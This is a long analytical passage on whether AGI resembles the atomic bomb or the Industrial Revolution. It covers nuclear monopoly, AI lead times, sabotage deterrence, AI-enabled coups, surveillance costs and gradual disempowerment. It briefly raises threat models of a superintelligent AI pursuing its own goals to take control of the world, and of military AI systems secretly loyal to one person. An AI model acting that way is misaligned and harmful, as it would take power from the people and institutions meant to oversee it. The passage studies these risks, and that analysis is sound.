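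On one reading, the American nuclear advantage was decisive and the United States chose not to use it. The Soviet Union could not hit back at American cities, and the United States could have built bombs much faster if it had made them a priority. It could then have threatened to destroy any foreign plant that produced plutonium or enriched uranium. But American voters wanted their soldiers home, and Truman would have had to attack a country that had recently been an ally. Another obstacle was that the people most convinced that war was coming were also more hesitant to threaten it before the arsenal was larger, as the political scientist George Quester noted in *Nuclear Monopoly* (quoted in a forum post in *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*).

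On the other reading, the advantage was never decisive. In one early plan, the Soviet Union and its allies had 197 divisions to the West's 17, and the planners expected the Red Army to overrun most of Western Europe regardless of the bombing. The monopoly also did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

The second reading fits the years up to 1948 better. The first becomes more plausible around 1950, when the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union had only a few, but the American monopoly had ended by then. For most of the four years that monopoly lasted, the United States had too few bombs to win a war.

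The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Weapons and Warfare attributes the Soviet bomb to the Soviet scientists' own work, spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and the American government's published account of its own bomb project.

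### Why a few months might be decisive

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known case that AI could give one project control of the world. Bostrom compares how long an AI system takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the rise takes days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before anyone else has started, but if it takes decades, rivals have time to copy each step. Bostrom looked at several technological races of the 20th century and found that the runner-up was typically between a few months and a few years behind. So if the rise took about a year, the leader might or might not finish before a rival started.

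Bostrom asked why the United States hadn't used its nuclear monopoly to take control of the world. He pointed to things that hold human organisations back, such as fear of a damaging failure, moral doubts and disagreement among the people whose cooperation they need. A superintelligent AI system pursuing its own goal might have none of these, so American restraint after 1945 is weak evidence of what such a system would do if it were free to act.

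In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner considers leads between governments. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost a few hundred soldiers and Iraq lost tens of thousands. He attributes the difference to the coalition's lead of 20 or 30 years in sensors, stealth and guided weapons. He argues that if superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a country only a year or two ahead might have an equally large advantage. During the fastest part of the change, even a lead of months might be enough to give a country that advantage.

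The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that some measure of ability multiplies by four every year at today's pace. If progress runs s times as fast and the leader is L years ahead, the leader's ability exceeds the follower's by a factor of:

4^(s × L)

At fourfold growth per year, a three-month lead is worth a factor of 4^0.25, or about 1.4. If progress runs ten times faster, the same lead is worth a factor of 4^2.5, or 32.

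| Pace of progress | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Ten times as fast | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |

If the pace of AI research doubles, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, a three-month lead is worth what a six-month lead used to be. Mowshowitz made the same point in *On Kimi K3*, where he judged that the Chinese company Moonshot's July 2026 model was fewer months behind than its predecessors had been, "but the months are denser now". The bottom row applies only if AI research speeds up far more than it has so far.

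The formula also assumes that the follower stays the same number of months behind. That gap would grow if the leader sped up first, and the follower would catch up if software approached a limit. A factor of 32 on a test also does not necessarily give the leader 32 times as much military power.

The biggest problem is that turning better software into something that wins wars takes time. Suppose it takes two years because it means building factories and drones. With a three-month lead, the leader would spend the last 21 months facing a rival whose software is as good as the leader's was on the first day. If both countries' industries then doubled every year, as Binder expects of a fully automated economy, the country three months ahead would have only 19% more industry. A lead of months is much more likely to be decisive if the weapon is software, such as a tool for breaking into a rival's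 military networks, or if better AI greatly shortens the two years.

A lead may also be valuable to people who have no wish to dominate anyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development for safety only by as much as they lead authoritarian countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. No fixed number of months could be right, because the value of a month depends on how fast AI is progressing.

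### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, are a useful test of how long a lead lasts because their abilities are available to every country. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a public proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown by the 29 days since its release, to 93 days.

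Other researchers find longer lags. Epoch AI uses its capabilities index, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Follower | Test | Behind the frontier by |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Index used by Raschka | 2 months |
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch AI index | 4 months |
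| Best open-weight model, October 2026 | Epoch AI cyber index | 6–7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI tests | 8 months |
| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

The shortest estimates of the lag are probably too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison using 17 tests, put open models 4 to 6 months behind when the questions were public, but 8 to 10 months behind when they were private. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. A lag measured in months can also understate the gap in ability. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes nearly seven months.

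The same confusion affects claims that a lead has vanished. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took its high scores on general tests as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink. But when the British and American governments' AI institutes tested hacking, in the UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment, Kimi K3 did much worse than the newest frontier models. Amodei's estimate therefore held up better than the headlines suggested.

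The leading American companies are closer to each other than to the followers, at least in some fields. In October 2026 two of them refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16. OpenAI released its own refutation on October 26. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. If either company was ever the only one able to make this discovery, it was not for long. But one problem can't show that the two companies are equally capable in general, and a company might keep a more useful discovery secret.

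### What spreads and what stays put

Ideas spread easily because researchers change jobs, talk to one another and read each other's papers. Rivals also learn where to look just from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But even a rival that knew the method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model, and the leader would make further progress in that time.

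A rival can also train its model on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. Developers have used only about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, to transfer much of a DeepSeek model's reasoning ability to smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company match broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It works better for narrow skills than for general ones, and it stops working if the leader keeps its best model to itself. How much Chinese companies have gained from it is disputed. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused several of them of unauthorized distillation in September, while Moonshot had said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's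 design.

Theft could close a lead in AI faster than it closed the American lead in the atomic bomb. The information Klaus Fuchs passed on from the Manhattan Project saved Soviet scientists time, but they still had to build reactors and plants to produce plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

Running a downloaded model can still take a lot of chips. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup recommended by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla says that such models are open but that most people who have them can't run them. A country with the same model as its rival but a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies,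 so having the same software doesn't give it the same power.

Chips are the main thing China lacks. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power, yet puts China's best models only six and a half months behind. This is partly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad and smuggle others in. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* estimates that rented chips provide nearly a quarter of China's computing power and smuggled chips a fifth. New American rules on renting took effect in November 2026. A person familiar with Moonshot told VOA that if the company lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests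 that China's lag could grow to nine months.

Unreleased models spread least of all. Every lag in the table starts from the day a proprietary model became public, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company used its best model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that appeared four months behind would actually be seven months behind. As AI does more of the research, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their best models private, and outsiders will find it harder to know how long any lead is.

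### Ding's theory of how countries rise

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks people pay too much attention to who is first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries overtake their rivals by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, whether or not they invented it or dominate the industry that makes it. To do this, a country needs a large number of ordinary engineers and technicians, and schools that train them, more than it needs a few brilliant scientists. He tests the theory on three periods:

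- Britain in the first Industrial Revolution. The usual explanation is Britain's dominance in cotton and other new industries. Ding emphasises iron machinery, which spread through many industries because Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt it. France had excellent scientists but fewer such people.
- The United States from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led in chemicals and was a strong rival in electrical equipment. The United States overtook Britain and stayed ahead of Germany by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, with the help of widespread training in mechanical engineering.
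- Japan in the late 20th century. Japanese companies took over much of the market for consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected Japan to become the leading economy. It never did. Ding argues that American businesses spread computers more widely because American universities trained more people in computer science and software.

The Japanese case is the most useful because the theory has to explain why Japan did not overtake the United States. Japan should have done so if dominating the newest industries were enough.

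On this view, a six-month lead in AI models hardly matters, because adoption takes decades. The country whose businesses use AI best will gain the most, and that may not be the country that makes the most popular models. Mozilla counted seven Chinese models among the ten that developers used most on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in August 2026. Those models may be helping American companies adopt AI as much as they help Chinese companies.

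Three cases are very few, and each has other explanations. Japan also had a property crash and an ageing population, and the United States had a much larger home market. A more serious criticism is that the theory assumes people must learn to use the technology. If AGI can do the work of an engineer, a country with too few engineers could run more copies of it instead of building more universities. Chips and electricity would then play part of the role that Ding gives to education. The theory therefore applies better to AI that helps skilled workers than to AI that replaces them.

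### Weapons and first possession

Ding's theory is about economic power over decades, but wars can be much shorter. Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the theory to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They studied electricity and argued that general-purpose technologies change warfare slowly and broadly, partly by strengthening the industries that supply an army. They expect AI to do the same.

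Some weapons fit this pattern. Britain was the first country to use tanks, in 1916, but in 1940 the German army defeated France with tanks that were mostly no better than the French ones. The Germans combined them more effectively with radios, aircraft and fast-moving infantry. Britain also pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan got far more out of it in the Second World War. Being first was worth little in these cases, because an army or navy had to reorganise around the weapon before it was much use.

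The atomic bomb needed less reorganisation, so having it first mattered more. Japan had no comparable weapon and no way to get one in time, but it was already close to defeat. The bomb was of limited use against the Soviet Union until the United States had many more bombs and aircraft to carry them.

Cyber weapons may be the best candidate for an AI weapon that works as soon as somebody has it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each, before the updates containing the fixes reached users. A frontier developer that is six or seven months ahead in hacking can find such weaknesses long before people with open models do, and can use that time either to attack or to warn the software's owners. The lead is worth most to an attacker when defenders are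 slow, and would be worth much less if they fixed every weakness within a week.

### Whether rivals would sabotage the leader

A country that expects to lose everything to a rival's superintelligence has a strong reason to act before the rival builds it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based a theory of deterrence on this incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project for fear that the state would either succeed and dominate them or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

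The sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival might start by spying, then corrupt a training run with a hidden cyberattack, then attack power stations and cooling systems more openly, and finally bomb the data centres. Since every state would know this, none would try to race ahead alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this situation, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide.

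Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND pointed out in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the nuclear doctrine works differently. It threatens retaliation after an attack, which everybody would notice. Sabotage has to come before the danger is certain, so it is closer to the preventive war that the United States rejected in the 1940s.

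A rival also has to know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states could easily miss the approach of superintelligence or attack because of a false alarm. There is no equivalent of a missile launch to detect, and the most important progress may be better algorithms, which satellites can't see. If AI research ran ten times faster, the formula above would compress 30 months of progress into three, and a rival might still be debating the evidence when it became too late to act. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence doesn't require certainty, because a state that thinks an attack is fairly likely may hold back even if it doesn't know exactly what would provoke one.

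It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a state could not count on stopping a rival this way. The target could spread its computing power over many sites and protect it better, and its researchers would still know what they had learned. Past attacks on nuclear programmes give his argument some support. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its weapons work into secret facilities. The Stuxnet computer virus destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, which delayed Iran's enrichment programme but did not end it.

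The targets in both cases were also much weaker than the United States or China. Great powers have been more restrained with each other. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, and it considered striking China's in 1963 and 1964 but decided not to. Governments might be less cautious with AI, because a cyberattack is cheaper and easier to deny than a bombing raid. But if only the lower steps of escalation are credible, the threat may slow the leader by just a few weeks, and whether that is enough depends on how far behind the rival is.

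## How power can concentrate without a decisive invention

A technology that arrives in many pieces over many decades can still leave some countries, and some people within them, with far more power than the rest. Britain became the strongest country of the 19th century without any single weapon to explain it, and nothing it had was as far ahead of its rivals' technology as the atomic bomb was in 1945. Yet in 1842 it imposed a peace treaty on China, which had more than ten times Britain's population.

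### Britain's lead in manufacturing

Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
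| South Asia | 24.5% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |

British manufacturing grew only about 2% a year faster than the world's between 1750 and 1880, but over 130 years that was enough to increase Britain's share of world manufacturing twelvefold.

China and India declined in absolute terms too. Estimates by the historian Paul Bairoch imply that between 1750 and 1913, industrial output per person fell by more than half in China and by more than two-thirds in India. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* reprints these estimates with a warning that they are far from perfect. British factories were only part of the reason for the decline. The East India Company won control of Bengal after a battle in 1757, when steam engines were used for little except pumping water, and British tariffs made it hard for Indian weavers to sell their cloth in Britain.

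Industry then widened Britain's military advantage. In the First Opium War of 1839–42, the iron steamship *Nemesis* could attack up shallow Chinese rivers whatever the wind. In 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns, artillery and river gunboats killed about 10,000 men and lost about 50. The army had built a railway across the desert to get there. These victories depended on many technologies, so Britain's opponents could not have caught up by copying just one. Some states without much industry bought modern weapons, and Ethiopia used imported rifles and artillery to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

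Britain tried to stop its technology from spreading. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824, and Parliament restricted exports of many machines until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned how cotton mills worked during his apprenticeship, left for the United States and helped to build one there from memory. By 1900 the United States manufactured more than Britain. Modern History Sourcebook's *Tables Illustrating the Spread of Industrialization* gives different estimates, with Britain's share of world manufacturing falling from 31.8% in 1870 to 14.0% in 1913. On either set of estimates, Britain's share never exceeded about a third, and it lost its lead within a few decades of its peak.

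Power therefore spread as industry did, but mostly to countries that could industrialise themselves. Britain also kept some of what it had gained while it was ahead. It took Hong Kong in the First Opium War and held it until 1997, about a century after losing its lead in manufacturing.

### When one country grows faster

A gap of 2% a year took Britain more than a century to turn into dominance. With explosive growth, a similar change could take a decade. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows at 30% a year while everyone else grows at 3%. After t years, its output compared with everyone else's is:

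(1/3) × (1.30/1.03)ᵗ

| Years | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 15 | 92% |
| 20 | 97% |

If every country spent the same percentage of its output on defence, after ten years the leader would spend more than three times as much as all the others combined, and it would not need any weapon they lacked.

The result depends heavily on how long the others take to start growing as fast as the leader. If they also began growing at 30% after three years, the leader's share would stop rising at 40%. A lead of a few months would hardly change the shares.

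Tom Davidson asks how far this process could go in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He assumes that AI and robots can do all work, so a country can turn extra output into extra labour. A bigger economy might then grow faster than a smaller one, and an early lead would widen by itself. In a footnote, he gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At 3% growth, it is 14 years ahead. If the rival stays 14 years behind on the same path, and the leader's economy comes to double every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

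Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only under demanding conditions:

- It would need more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A group of allies could also meet this condition.
- It would have to accept lower output for a while. No country makes everything it needs, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-production machines.
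- It would have to stop its technology from spreading, which means preventing its own companies from making very profitable sales abroad.

On the condition about size, Davidson writes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the United States would go from 25% of the world total to about 72%. Britain started from a very small share, so its rise is a weaker precedent than it seems. It shows that a small country can come to make a quarter or a third of the world's manufactures, but no country in that period went from a quarter to nearly three quarters.

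Davidson is least sure whether a country could stop technology from spreading. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad, for example to German manufacturers. German factories might then build the first advanced robots, and Germany would use them to build more. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thought secrets would become much easier to keep once AI systems had replaced human researchers, since no people would be left to leak them or spy. That may be true of the research, but a foreign buyer could still take a robot apart to learn how it works.

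A group of allies seems most likely to succeed. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and they have restricted China's access to AI chips. But their companies would want to sell to the rest of the world, and any ally might fear that a smaller group would later leave it behind in the same way.

Davidson thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, though this is less likely. It might acquire $1 trillion of factories and robots while it had a monopoly on the best AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company's capital would have to double every month for nine months to overtake it. Davidson originally expected capital to take about a year to double just after AGI, but later wrote that faster doubling seemed more plausible if AI software had already improved very rapidly.

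Poorer countries could find it harder to catch up than the United States did in the 19th century. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) points out that these countries have grown quickly since the Second World War by bringing in foreign machines and methods for their underused workers. If machines no longer need workers, a large workforce stops being a reason to invest there. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

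### Engels' pause and the end of wages

A country can also become much richer without most of its people sharing in the gains. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Profits took a growing share of national income. Allen called this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845.

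Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to new technology that made capital more valuable while it was still scarce. Owners reinvested their profits until Britain had far more machinery per worker. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. On Allen's figures, the pause lasted longer than most people's working lives, but another economic historian, Gregory Clark, finds faster wage growth in the early decades, so it may have been shorter or milder.

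The recovery depended on machines needing people to run them. As machines accumulated, owners competed for workers, which raised wages. Trammell and Patel argue that robots able to do all the work would end this process, and that almost all income would eventually go to the robots' owners.

Trammell and Patel measure how unequal incomes could become with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In America, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and every kind of wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would also rise to about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Income inequality could rise even further because poorer Americans own houses more than company shares, and a cheap house earns nothing from automation.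 The coefficient for publicly traded shares is above 0.9.

This argument requires nearly full automation. As long as people remain essential for some valuable work, wages could make up an even larger share of income than they do now, because those people would have so much capital to work with. A pause in wage growth like the one Allen describes could still come first, if AI replaced workers in many jobs before labor for the remaining jobs became scarce enough to be well paid.

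Later, industrialisation also brought political power to British workers. In 1832 only about one man in five could vote. By the mid-1880s most men could, and in 1918 Parliament extended the vote to almost all men and many women. In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho describe one explanation, which is that industry needed workers who could read and lived close together in cities, and these workers could organise a strike if the elite refused them a vote. If workers are no longer needed, they cannot gain anything by refusing to work.

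Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic. Rich countries pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose work employers hardly value, so governments can support people for reasons other than their labour. This is weaker evidence about a country where nobody works, because pensioners have working relatives and most taxpayers expect to grow old. Trammell and Patel add that people whose labour nobody needs can still have power because they can cause destruction. That might give the public some influence, but bargaining this way would be much more dangerous than striking.

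### Rule without willing soldiers

People also limit their rulers by refusing to carry out orders. In the report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this limit and let a small group take over a country. Davidson explained the argument in an interview on AXRP (episode 46, 2025).

Military coups depend largely on what soldiers expect one another to do, a point Davidson draws from *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Few soldiers want to fight their own colleagues, so most will join whichever side seems certain to win. The plotters capture a radio station, announce that the army supports them and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest believe the announcement. But the new rulers still need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana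 that faced so much opposition that it eventually handed power back.

Established democracies rarely have military coups. Davidson worries more about an elected leader who removes the checks on their own power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. A leader with much better AI than the courts, legislators and opposition parties could use it to help outmanoeuvre them. The leader could also use AI systems that follow orders to replace officials who might object.

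Soldiers are the most important case. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president who wanted to seize power could not count on their help. Davidson thinks current law might allow the armed forces to buy robots that simply obeyed the president. Secret loyalty would be more dangerous, because one person might be able to seize power if a tenth of the military's AI systems secretly served them and the others did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

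A ruler could concentrate power without the best AI in the world, using machines just good enough to replace the people who might refuse orders. The largest obstacle is that robots are still far from doing most of what soldiers do. Replacing an army's troops would take years, and legislators could see the purchases in its budget and insist that the machines obey the law rather than one person. A robot army also needs technicians, fuel and spare parts, so a ruler would have to automate much more than the infantry to stop depending on people who could refuse. Slow replacement gives a democracy time to respond, but someone has to check whom the machines obey before the soldiers are gone.

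### Watching 100 million cameras

Surveillance requires much less than a robot army. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated what it would cost to have AI watch all of the roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States. He assumed that a model looked at one picture every ten seconds, that each picture took 1,000 tokens, and that an open model cost 10 cents per million tokens. The yearly cost is then:

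- pictures per camera: 31.5 million seconds / 10 = 3.15 million
- cost per camera: 3.15 million × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens = $315
- cost of all cameras: $315 × 100 million = $31.5 billion

Doing the same with people would be practically impossible. If one guard could watch 20 screens, watching every camera day and night would take 21 million guards working 40 hours a week, about an eighth of the American labour force.

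Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would cut the cost to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a faster fall, 13-fold a year, but that figure comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, not from reading camera images.

The estimate covers only the AI. Many cameras belong to shops and homeowners, and the government would first have to get their pictures by law, purchase or force. The cameras would produce 864 billion pictures a day, so a model that raised a false alarm on one picture in a million would raise 864,000 false alarms a day. A cautious police force would need many people to check them, though a government that mainly wanted to frighten its opponents might not bother.

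Patel's most important point is that a government can do this with AI that everyone has. If the leading companies refused to help, the government could wait about a year and download an open model good enough to describe what a camera sees. Citizens could use the same model, but they have no police force to act on what it finds. Patel thinks AI gives everyone more leverage on the assets and authority they already have, so it helps governments most because they start with the most.

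### Losing influence without a seizure

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Companies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Companies needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and people made almost everything that other people read or watched. As AI takes over these roles, there is less reason for these institutions to consider what people want. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't. People's losses of influence can also reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of its tax from AI companies may listen to them more than to voters, which makes it harder for voters to get the companies regulated.

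Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people will still own the companies and machines even if they no longer earn wages. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income goes to those owners, so he expects power to end up with a small number of investors, executives and officials. He guesses that a future in which developers make AI do what they intend but everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The people at the top would have strong reason to keep their power and would be few enough to agree on how to do it.

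Owning something does not always mean controlling it, however. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the King's name, but the King does not decide how the government spends the money. AI systems that ran a company might likewise leave its owners rich but with little say in how it is run. But kings resisted losing their power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. If today's owners and officials are as unwilling to give up power, a struggle seems more likely than a gradual loss of influence that they don't notice.

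Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out such struggles. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that they include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process. People react to what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who fear losing their jobs or influence might likewise organise against AI long before the loss occurred. Jedlička calls an abrupt social change of this kind a "social singularity". It would make a smooth decline less likely, but it could end badly, since a frightened public might support a leader who promised to take charge of everything.

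The timing of resistance also matters. People can strike while they still have jobs, and they can pressure the government while it needs their taxes. If Kulveit and his colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, these methods would work best early on, when the danger is hardest to see.

### What limits the concentration of power

Competition among developers makes it harder for one company to dominate, because customers who can switch between AIs of similar quality keep more of the gains for themselves. It also makes it harder for a politician to get better AI than everyone else. It does less to restrain a government, which can buy from whichever company agrees to its terms. Patel adds that the US government can pressure any AI developer, because it controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces competition law and has contracts with the companies that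 supply chips and cloud computing.

Open-weight models have a similarly mixed effect. They give journalists, opposition parties and smaller countries AI close to the best within months, which weakens anyone whose plan depends on exclusive access. But they also let a government avoid the conditions that companies attach to their own models. Running many copies still requires chips, which a state can afford more easily than its critics can.

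American law protects people from surveillance less than they might expect. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches often does not cover information people have given to a bank or phone company, and agencies can buy some of it. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of where someone's phone has been, so Patel goes too far in saying that no such data has any protection. The government can also stretch existing laws. After 2001 the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a power to collect "relevant" records. Congress ended the programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it to the press. If AI systems loyal only to the agency had been doing Snowden's job, the public might never have found out.

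Wider ownership of AI companies would address the problem of income most directly. Politicians have begun to consider it. Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*, reports that both President Trump and progressive Democrats have floated the idea of public ownership. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they would give citizens over the capital itself:

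- Universal basic income: the government taxes the owners and sends everyone cash. Citizens have no control over the capital except through their votes.
- A sovereign wealth fund: the government owns shares and distributes the dividends, as Alaska's fund does with its oil wealth. It can vote as a shareholder, and it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad.
- Universal basic capital: each citizen owns shares directly, perhaps with limits on selling them.
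- Universal basic capital with "kill switches": each citizen owns particular machines and can shut them down, much as workers today can stop production by striking.

Trammell and Ho know that the last idea sounds cartoonish, and that giving millions of people the power to switch off essential equipment would be very risky. They include it to show what real control over capital would look like. Ordinary shares give much less control, because they have value only while courts enforce the owner's rights. Giving every American shares would also do nothing for people in countries with no AI companies to tax or own.

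The best form of ownership depends on whom citizens most need protection from. A national fund could stop a few investors from receiving nearly all the income from AI. But it would also give the government votes in the companies that supply its police and army, so it would offer little protection against a president who wanted to stay in power.

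## What each comparison asks of governments

People who compare AGI to the atomic bomb usually want the state to control it, keep its methods secret and stop it from spreading, while those who compare it to the Industrial Revolution usually want to leave it in private hands and regulate particular uses. Governments tried the first approach with the bomb and the second with factories, with more mixed results in both cases than the comparisons suggest. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought the disagreement into the American courts.

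### State control of the bomb

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima. It gave a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissile material and of nearly all the plants that could make it. Companies could run these plants under contract. Information about making atomic weapons or fissile material was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone who had never worked for the government.

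British scientists had helped to design the bomb, but the Act's secrecy cut Britain off from American results, so Britain built its own and tested it in 1952. The state monopoly also prevented a nuclear power industry from developing until 1954, when Congress let companies own and run reactors under licence. The strictest controls on civilian use therefore lasted eight years. AI has far more civilian uses than uranium had in 1946, so the pressure to relax a state monopoly on it would probably come sooner.

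The United States also proposed international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet cooperation, and it went no further.

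Baruch's plan drew on a report by a group of American officials, businessmen and scientists. The group had considered a simpler rule, under which countries could use atomic energy as they liked if they promised not to build bombs, and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. It rejected this rule because much the same mines and plants supply both power stations and bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended to do with its uranium.

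### Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

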